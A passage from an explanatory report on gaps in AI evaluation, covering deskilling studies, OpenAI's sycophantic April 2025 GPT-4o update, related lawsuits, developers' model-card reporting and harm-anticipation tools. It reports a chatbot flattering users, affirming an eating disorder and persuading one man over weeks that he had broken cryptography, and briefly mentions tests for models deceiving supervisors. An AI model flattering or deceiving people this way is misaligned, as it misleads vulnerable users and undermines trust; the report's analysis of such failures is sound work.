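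Nobody had ordered the extra work, and many employees enjoyed it at the time. They talked about momentum while prompting, but looking back over a longer period, some felt stretched and unable to switch off. All of this would appear as a gain in output per worker, and it would not show up in time per task, because each task may well have been quicker. Ye warned that managers can come to expect the extra output, and that tired people make worse decisions.

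The study has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a busy year or an ambitious company. It covers one firm, and the researchers described the work as still in progress. It is good evidence of how AI can add to people's work, but it cannot show how common this is or how many hours AI adds.

### If the tool stays available

People who build or buy these tools can reasonably reply that lost skills do not matter if the tool is always available. Most people cannot work out a square root by hand, and they manage well without the skill. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument, and they left code-writing questions off their quiz partly because an AI query or a web search can easily fix a syntax error.

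If leaving the software on makes up for lost skill, doctors using it should do at least as well as they did before they had it. In the Polish figures, the rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, against 28.4 before. The gap is small enough to be chance, and a better system might close it, but a hospital cannot assume that the software will make up for whatever its doctors have lost.

The reply also assumes that nobody needs the skill to check the tool. In Tempe, Uber's software was on throughout, but the operator who was supposed to catch its mistakes had stopped watching. Fortune (2025) notes that aviation professionals have also relied too much on automation at the expense of safety. In programming, people still do much of the checking. Reviewers were the bottleneck in Chen and Stratton's data. Debugging is a large part of reviewing, and it was where the gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was widest.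 If AI becomes reliable enough to review its own code, this objection will be much weaker. Until then, a company whose junior staff delegate everything to AI depends on reviewers who learned to program without it.

The reply is strongest for skills people use only to produce something the tool produces as well or better, and weakest for skills they use to notice the tool's mistakes. It also matters who bears the loss, because an employer can keep paying for the software, but an employee who changes jobs may lose access to it. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

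### Why speed came first

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling from AI in its 2019 guidelines. But when Budzyń and colleagues searched the medical literature up to November 2024, they found no original research on whether it happened in colonoscopy, although there had been at least 20 randomised trials of whether AI increased detection.

Problem framing is a better explanation than a lack of data or commercial interest. If the problem is that doctors miss polyps, the natural test is whether they miss fewer with AI help, and their performance without it matters only as a baseline. Data were available, since the Polish team worked from ordinary examination records. Commercial interest does not fully explain it either. Mori had received consultancy fees from Olympus, which made the AI system in the study, and still helped to publish a result that was bad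 for it. Anthropic likewise supported and publicised an experiment that could put people off coding assistants.

Money probably matters more in ordinary workplaces. Employers pay for AI tools and get the extra output immediately, while workers bear most of the harm when they lose a skill or an evening. Companies already have data on pull requests, but testing what their staff can do without AI would take time away from work.

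Such tests are also becoming harder to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after the researchers gave stricter instructions. METR lost many of its most enthusiastic AI users when it asked them to give up the tools for half their tasks. As people depend more on AI, fewer will agree to take part in experiments that could measure that dependence.

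## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. It found that users' approval, which had helped to train the model, can be as misleading as it was in METR's trial of programmers.

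Researchers call this behavior *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting quirks of the people who rate its replies. It can be dangerous as well as irritating. In an exchange that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating their hunger, and it wrote them.

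### A reward for pleasing people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, explains how the company updates its models. Late in training, the model writes replies to a prompt and a set of *reward signals* scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

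The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, involving fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a model could come to flatter users without anyone deciding that it should. Someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

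Using the ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate a reply moments after reading it, before acting on it. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### The checks before release

OpenAI ran four main kinds of check on such updates.

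| Check | What it examined | What it found in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Replies to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some thought its behavior slightly off |
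| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But company staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec discouraged it, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had become part of the release tests, so the harm was unmeasured in this report's terms.

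OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test scores because a few expert testers felt uneasy about it. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' concerns. That was harder to see at the time, because the testers had only a vague impression, while several numbers were favourable.

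The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

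### Why flattery passed

One of the two problem frames behind these checks was that ChatGPT might not be useful enough, with user approval as the evidence of usefulness. Flattery raises approval, so it was likely to look like an improvement in the user trial. A larger trial would have given the same result with more confidence, and more patient records would likewise not have revealed the fault in the hospital risk score.

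In the other frame, the problem was that someone might get dangerous material out of the model, and harm meant forbidden content in a reply. A reply that calls a business plan brilliant contains nothing forbidden, so a tester reading it alone would find little to object to, even if the user had received forty such replies and quit a job to pursue the plan.

The checks therefore accounted for satisfied users and attackers, but hardly for well-meaning users who liked the replies and were worse off because of them. The safety tests did include sensitive questions that ordinary people ask about suicide and health, but OpenAI acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

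The case of Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, suggests how agreement can build up until the whole conversation is more alarming than any single compliment. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Brooks had not finished high school and was musing about mathematics when ChatGPT began to praise his ideas. Over several weeks it persuaded him he had broken modern cryptography. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him it was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent.

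### Tests that follow people over time

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *interaction harms* for harms that develop through repeated use, such as unhealthy attachment, manipulation and over-reliance. Most published safety tests examine single replies to prompts that researchers wrote, so they can miss these harms. Replies that are harmless on their own may add up to a harmful pattern, or a model may start to behave badly only after many turns. The prompts also represent one typical user, but a model may respond differently to somebody who is distressed or treats it as a friend. And because the tests measure only what the model writes, they cannot establish whether a friendly reply makes somebody dependent.

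Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers start with a realistic situation, such as a person who relies on a sympathetic chatbot and puts off seeing a therapist. The researchers then write down how they think the model's behavior affects that person and measure the effect, perhaps with questionnaires about mood or regret, or by observing whether people follow the model's advice.

They can study this in three ways, each with drawbacks:

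- Logs of real conversations are realistic and plentiful, but companies hold most of them, they raise privacy concerns, and they rarely establish what caused a change in the user.
- Experiments with volunteers can establish causes, but they are expensive and somewhat artificial. Researchers also cannot ethically expose vulnerable people to a harm in order to measure it.
- Simulated users, played by another AI model, are safe to experiment on, but they can misrepresent real people, especially those from marginalised groups.

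Once researchers have established that a behavior harms people, developers could check each release for it with a quick test of the model's replies, instead of repeating a long experiment.

A test of flattery might give some volunteers a flattering chatbot and others a candid one for a month, then compare their decisions. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, about one every ten weeks, so a month-long trial of each would have slowed it down considerably. The results can also be hard to interpret. In a four-week MIT Media Lab trial cited in the Florida complaint, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. That does not establish that ChatGPT made them lonely, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

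The idea was not foreign to OpenAI, since Lama Ahmad, one of the paper's authors, works there.

### What OpenAI counted afterwards

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August with OpenAI's next main model, reported sycophancy scores of 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among subscribers.

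Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) disclosed that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later, which a test of only the first reply would have missed.

In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of trouble. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The last column gives the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards in difficult test conversations, for the August and October versions of GPT-5.

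| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Acceptable replies, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

The rates are uncertain because the conditions are rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, enough to account for most of the 560,000 people in the first row. The system will also miss some affected people. The rates do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some people in any large population have these symptoms. The useful comparison would be with similar people who do not use a chatbot, or with the same people before they started.

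The scores do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its models handled badly. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They found that the October model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The automated scores might suggest a larger improvement, but they compare the October model with a different model.

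OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. In an addendum to the system card, it defines the new test as checking that the model does not produce "disallowed content" related to unhealthy dependence. The test brings a neglected harm into view, but it still looks for forbidden replies. By Ibrahim and colleagues' argument, the test would be a sound shortcut only if studies of people had established which replies make them dependent.

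By 2026 OpenAI was looking beyond single conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another, so that the model can recognise when an ordinary-looking request is dangerous. In tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. The work covers only such acute dangers, not a user's gradual slide into isolation or overconfidence.

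### The lawsuits

Lawsuits have put whole conversations on the public record. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The same day, the company published its post about weakening safeguards and referred to "recent heartbreaking cases". Many other private suits followed. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that most claim OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, in May 2024, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

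State governments joined the legal action against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued on 1 June, and eleven days later 42 attorneys general demanded records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). On 14 October, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits. These mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas and California filed further suits, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

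OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states' claims are allegations. OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic, that it had no release test for sycophancy, and that it was wrong to release the update. It has not admitted that it wanted a sycophantic model, as Florida alleges. Florida calls sycophancy a feature designed to prolong conversations, which would bring OpenAI more training data and subscriptions. As evidence, it cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It is hard to infer design from that ratio without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

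The complaint also blurs the difference between the April update and GPT-4o in general. Raine died by mid-April 2025, before the update came out, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. A claim about GPT-4o in general needs other evidence, and OpenAI's remark that staff had long discussed the model's sycophancy may help the plaintiffs.

### Commercial pressure and haste

Florida attributes the missing safeguards to OpenAI's haste. It alleges that in 2024 the company moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day, and cut months of testing to a week. Employees objected at the time, and the complaint quotes the company's own preparedness team as conceding that the process had been "squeezed". If this is accurate, haste may explain much about the original model.

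It explains less about the April update. OpenAI ran its usual checks, received the results and discussed the testers' doubts before releasing it. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same favourable scores, because none of them measured sycophancy. A lack of data does not explain the missing test either, since OpenAI published a sycophancy score just over three months after withdrawing the update. It began measuring sycophancy once it had decided that a model's personality was a safety matter. This is what one would expect if the earlier framing had kept the harm out of the tests.

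Commercial interest is harder to separate from the frame, because people also pay for a chatbot they like. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but its user trials had looked at patterns of use. The pressure to please continued after the withdrawal. When users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April, but this announcement reported that internal tests had found no rise in it.

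OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which fits its description of a mistake better than Florida's description of a deliberate feature, although public ridicule also gave the company a commercial reason to act. The internal records that the 42 attorneys general have demanded could help settle which description is right, particularly if they show what staff thought a rise in usage meant when they approved the release.

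## What AI developers report when they release a model

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a *model card* or *system card*, a document that describes the model and the developer's tests of it. Buyers and regulators mostly rely on these documents because repeating the tests takes expertise and computing power, so they can easily miss a harm that the developer leaves out. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, though one company's oversight is weak evidence of what the industry normally reports.

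In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored what more than 50 developers published alongside 186 models released between 2018 and September 2025. They compared these developers' own (*first-party*) reports with outsiders' (*third-party*) evaluations. The third-party evaluations came from 248 sources published after the models' release, 211 of them written entirely by third parties. Some of the researchers had contributed to models or evaluations in the sample, but they scored everything by the same rules. The figures below come from the version of the study for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

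### Seven categories and a four-point scale

The study covers seven kinds of social impact that a developer can assess without knowing how customers will use the model, and it scores each report from 0 to 3 on each kind. For bias, a report scores 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 1 if its only mention is "we check for bias", 2 if it gives a result on a named test, and 3 if it gives a result with enough detail for a reader to understand how the developer got it.

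The scoring rules for energy and money are slightly different. A developer that reports which chips it used and how long it ran them scores 1 for environmental costs, because a reader could make a rough estimate from that. The scale measures how much a developer discloses, not how good the test or the model is, so a company that carefully documents a badly biased model scores 3.

| Category | What a report might include | Release reports with any information | Results from outsiders |
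|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Whether the model associates certain jobs with men | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content | How often it produces hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Whether it works worse in some languages | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental costs | Electricity used in training | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy | Whether it reveals personal details from its training data | 32 (17%) | 162 |
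| Financial costs | Spending on computing | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data or review harmful material | 15 (8%) | 0 |

(One outside source can produce many results, because it may test many models.)

Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. A developer gets a zero for every category its report leaves out, while an outside study is scored only in the categories it tested, so a privacy paper's score doesn't fall because it ignores carbon emissions. Release reports gave some information in about a third of all cases, and those cases scored about 1.7, calculated from the study's averages for each type of organisation. When developers address a subject, they therefore still disclose less than outsiders do, but the gap is about one point rather than two.

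The 0.77 overstates what developers report at release, because it includes evaluations they published later. Companies' release reports alone average 0.56. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results a year and a half later, when many people were already using the model.

None of the outside results cover the people who label data and moderate content. The study included outside papers only if they were peer reviewed, so a newspaper's investigation of moderators' pay would not have counted. Even without that rule, outsiders would struggle to fill this gap, because only the developer and its contractors know how many people did the work, in which countries, and for what pay.

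### Falling scores and a partial recovery

These are the average scores of release reports in selected quarters:

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Labour | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| July to September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| July to September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
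| April to June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Four models are too few to establish what was normal in 2022, and the mix of developers changed as more companies entered the market. Comparing each developer with its own earlier releases partly avoids this problem. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent model. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

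Reporting on bias and sensitive content recovered in the third quarter of 2025, although only 11 models came out that quarter. Environmental reporting fell further, and reporting on labour stayed at zero. The data end there, so they do not show whether the recovery lasted.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies' openness, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that drop may come from new questions and newly included companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* (2025), the whole industry is opaque about training data, the computing used in training, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Companies were more willing to publish evaluations of what their models can do and what risks they pose.

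### No method or no incentive

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in building or testing models, five of them at for-profit companies. They conclude that developers omit some subjects because nobody has a reliable way to measure them, and others because reporting them brings no benefit.

Environmental impact is the clearest case of missing incentives, because developers used to report it. Meta's release reports average 2.75 out of 3 in this category. The basic calculation is simple. If a company trains a model by running 1,000 chips at 700 watts each for 30 days, the chips use 1,000 × 0.7 × 720 = 504,000 kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that is about 200 tonnes, excluding cooling. Emissions depend on where the data centre is, and one interviewee complained that some computing providers will not disclose even its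 zip code. But a developer in that position could still publish its electricity use.

An interviewee at another company gave a simpler explanation, that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad. Here the companies' interests seem to explain the lack of reporting better than their framing of the problem does.

Reuel and colleagues' explanation for privacy and labour, that nobody has a method, is less convincing. Privacy is hard to test thoroughly, because failing to extract somebody's address from a model does not prove that nobody else could, but outsiders still published 162 privacy results. For labour, the study's appendix lists three established sets of standards, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. A developer could start by stating what it paid its data labellers per hour.

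Universities and non-profits report about as little on labour as companies do, with average scores of 0.12 and 0.17 against 0.13. They do better on the environment, where universities average 1.50, non-profits 1.33 and companies 0.59. These averages are rough, because only 20 of the models come from universities and non-profits. But if commercial pressure caused the silence about labour, companies should do worse there too. That organisations with very different incentives all say so little about labour suggests that they share an idea of a model report as a description of a piece of software, which leaves out the people who prepared the data. An interviewee from a for-profit company said there had been little "evaluation or real discussion" of the subject.

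Developers seem to leave out bias for mixed reasons. A university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations exist for it. A model designer at a company said that the company gave bias reasonable consideration but did not make it a priority, and played it down because of the political climate. Ten interviews are too few to establish which reason is more common.

Sensitive content gets the most attention from both developers and outsiders, and accounts for about half of the outsiders' results. Interviewees said that it is easier to define than the other categories and that companies fear for their reputations. A chatbot's racist rant can embarrass its maker within hours, but slightly worse advice in Swahili probably won't. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if these "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation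 forces us".

### The tests available to developers

A developer can report only the tests that somebody has devised. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published from 2018 to 15 December 2023. All of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and they used a broad list of risks that included both weapons and unfair pay for data labellers. They found three gaps:

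- Most evaluations tested only text. Four tested audio and none tested video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed.
- Few evaluations covered malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm.
- Most examined a model's output in isolation, and few studied people using the model or its effects on society.

Evaluations were narrow even in the best-covered area, toxic content and unfair representation. Of the 95 evaluations in that area, 23 per cent measured bias by whether a model linked men and women with particular jobs. This approach came partly from two test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, which researchers had built for a different purpose, to find out whether software relied on stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun referred to. Given "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", for example, the software might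 assume that "she" means the nurse.

Developers later used these sets to measure bias in general, and OpenAI drew on the same idea to test its image generator DALL-E 2. Other researchers designed new tests for images and again chose gender and occupation. Tests like these ignore age, disability and religion. The researchers had inherited a definition of bias that left those out, and nobody had decided that they mattered less. Similarly, those who compared driverless cars with human drivers had inherited the police definition of a crash.

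This history helps reconcile the interviewees' accounts of bias. Bias tests existed, so developers could have reported something, but two-thirds of release reports contained nothing on bias. However, a researcher who wanted to know whether a model would treat disabled job applicants fairly might reasonably say that there was no test for that.

Since 2023 the gaps have changed unevenly. Developers and governments now test heavily for some kinds of malicious use. OpenAI has added tests for flattery and emotional reliance, which concern people's autonomy, but the tests still examine the model's replies rather than its users. Environmental harm has become less visible, at least in release reports. Google's reports have the highest average of any developer in Reuel and colleagues' sample, at 1.30, but they too became less detailed over time. Its researchers had listed a broad range of risks, but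 this evidently was not enough to keep those risks in its reports.

### Severe risks

Many leading developers organise their safety work around the risk that a powerful model might help somebody cause a catastrophe or might itself escape human control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) explains that companies' safety frameworks classify risks by what a model can do and set thresholds for those abilities. A company might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. It then tests for that ability, and the result determines what it does next. Bias scores rarely affect a release so directly.

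The European Union takes a similar approach in its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also includes harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the concerns of social-impact researchers.

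Under this frame, testers ask models to solve laboratory problems that a weapons maker would face, or to break into computer networks built for testing. To study loss of control, they check whether a model can work for long periods without help, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. METR's *time horizon* measures the length of tasks that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts have cited this measure as evidence of rapid progress.

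In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, and that the pace was increasing (reported in AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest*, 2026). At that rate, the length would grow from one hour to nearly six in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). There is no comparable public series for the wages of data labellers or the electricity used for each new model.

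These tests have faults like those of the social tests. *Open-World Evaluations* warns that a model may excel on automatically graded tasks without having the underlying ability. Such tests can also understate what a model can do. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which links published tests to the risks in the EU's code, found that changing the rule for combining scores can change how models rank. Suppose one model scores 10, 10 and 70 on three tests of dangerous ability, and another scores 40 on all three. The second looks more dangerous by average score (40 against 30), but the first looks more dangerous by highest score.

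Developers also do much of this testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards for advanced models and found that 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside testers worked for several developers, which in some cases helped to fund them. Outside checks can produce different results. When CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, examined a DeepSeek model, the model did well on the tests DeepSeek had reported and less well on a set the centre had held back.

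### What the critics leave out

Reuel and colleagues found testing reports from METR, the UK institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in models, but excluded them from their data because subjects such as biosecurity were outside the study's scope. A system card could therefore describe months of work on biological weapons risks without raising its score. Anthropic, which has published a detailed policy on severe risks, averages 0.51, less than half of Meta's 1.18. The scores are a fair comparison of social-impact reporting, but not a ranking of how seriously companies treat safety.

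The study's scope also excludes some social harms. Its categories come from a taxonomy by Irene Solaiman and colleagues that separates properties of a model from its effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of power. Reuel and colleagues scored only the properties of models, because a developer can assess these before anyone uses the product. That limit is sensible, but it leaves out much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because none of the seven categories obviously covers a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

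Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test models as though every user were a typical adult. Internal teams consist mostly of technical professionals, and a prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may seem like ordinary conversation to a child. The paper also argues that developers tend to design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It offers no data on release reports to support this, though the GPT-4o episode fits the description.

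Williams and Scurrell propose organising testing by the user's stage of life. This would draw attention to some neglected groups, including elderly people, who may be easier to deceive but still control their own money and medical care. Because the scheme covers only users, it would miss harm to people who label violent images for training sets and to towns next to data centres.

### The case for each priority

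The argument for putting severe risks first starts with how large the harms could be and how hard they would be to undo. Waymo could let its cars drive millions of miles and count the crashes, but nobody can sensibly wait to count engineered epidemics. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, which would justify a great deal of testing. If the chance were one in 100 million, the expected toll would be 0.01 deaths, and the testing staff might do more good by studying how the model responds to suicidal teenagers.

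Much of the dispute is about which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, and past records cannot settle it. Tests can show whether a model has the relevant ability, but not how many people would try to use it or whether other barriers would stop them. The evidence has become stronger in cybersecurity. Williams and Scurrell, who mainly write about harms to ordinary users, report that by mid-2026 models could find large numbers of previously unknown software vulnerabilities on their own.

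The companies' interests do not fully explain the attention to severe risks. Tests of dangerous abilities may suit the companies that run them, since a model that can break into a network is also an impressive product, and this probably makes companies more willing to publish the results. But a worrying result can also delay a release or attract regulators, and governments with no product to sell want the same tests. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to let the British and American institutes test its most advanced models for risks to national security and public safety.

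The argument for reporting social impacts starts with harm that is already happening. According to the Stanford AI Index, which Williams and Scurrell cite, documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Wider use of AI and closer press attention probably account for some of the increase, and the list will miss harms that build up slowly. Many of the people affected are not customers, so companies have little commercial reason to study these harms. Uncertainty about the future also does not justify withholding facts about the present, such as what a company paid its moderators last year.

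Supporters of each priority can accept much of the other side's case, because the two make different demands on developers. Developers need to test for severe risks before release, especially if they plan to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, because publication cannot be undone. Outsiders can test for bias and toxic content once the model is public, and they already do this in more detail than developers. But they cannot find out how much electricity the training used or how many moderators needed counselling unless the developer or its contractors disclose it. Collecting those figures takes some work, but very little of it would fall to the specialists who test models for biological weapons risks.

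## Attempts to bring more harms into view during design

Model reports often leave out a harm because the developers didn't think of it, or had no test for it, while designing the system. To identify more harms at that stage, researchers have proposed methods that prompt developers to imagine harms, consult or simulate people outside the team, or rely on a written assessment or outside review. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from small trials that count the harms people list but don't follow what happens to the product.

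### Prompting developers to imagine harms

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, asked authors to state the broader impacts of their work, including how people might misuse it. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford examined these statements in 35 papers for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020). Some authors treated harm as anything that might hold back the technology, or considered it only in connection with war and mass disaster. Others left the ethics to whoever would use their work, or wrote what amounted to promotion. A few did better, including one paper that mentioned possible harm to people who review and label data for a living, a group that model reports now hardly ever mention.

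Boyarskaya and her co-authors describe software that developers first built to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and that others later used to predict suicidal intent. Checklists may not help developers foresee such uses, because they tend to be general, and they can even narrow the range of harms that people consider. Boyarskaya and her co-authors recommend thinking through who is affected, including people who never use the system, and how they might come into contact with it. They did not test whether this helps.

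Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool that sits beside the window where a person writes instructions for a language model. It compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a stronger warning when more of the reports are similar. The user can then read the reports, along with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. The full version also has an editable diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and then to harms.

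The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI normally considered harms when writing prompts, which suggested that people needed reminding to do so.

In the main experiment, 42 Google employees listed possible harms from an AI email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids to think about software that detects toxic comments, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Those who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms on average than at the start, and those who had used a simpler version without the diagram named 3.0 more. The third group, which had used a conventional guide with questions and a list of harm types, named slightly fewer.

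At first most participants started from the software's faults, such as a wrong summary, but afterwards more of them started from who would use the software and for what. One said their attention had moved from "protecting the AI company" to the people using the product.

The quality of the harms is harder to judge. On average, raters considered the later harms no more likely or severe than the earlier ones, which could mean that participants had found several more harms of the same quality. But the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Four of the seven raters also co-wrote the paper, although they did not know which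 aid had produced which harm.

Farsight is meant to help developers notice harms they had not imagined, and there is fairly good evidence that it works for about an hour. The researchers tested people right after they used it, so nobody knows whether the habit lasts or changes any product. It offered no help in preventing the harms, which left some participants anxious. One warned that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it up on the wrong problems. The warning symbol relies on past news reports, so it cannot flag kinds of harm the news has not covered, though the generated suggestions may partly make up for this.

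### Students, chatbot users and simulated stakeholders

Other methods look beyond the development team. *ECHO* describes itself as participatory, but its participants were 251 students at two European universities, most of them studying science or technology. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each read two short scenarios about flawed AI in hiring or medical diagnosis. They chose up to two harms from a fixed list for a person or organisation in the scenario, such as a patient, a developer or a hospital. GPT-4 helped write the scenarios and also answered the questions.

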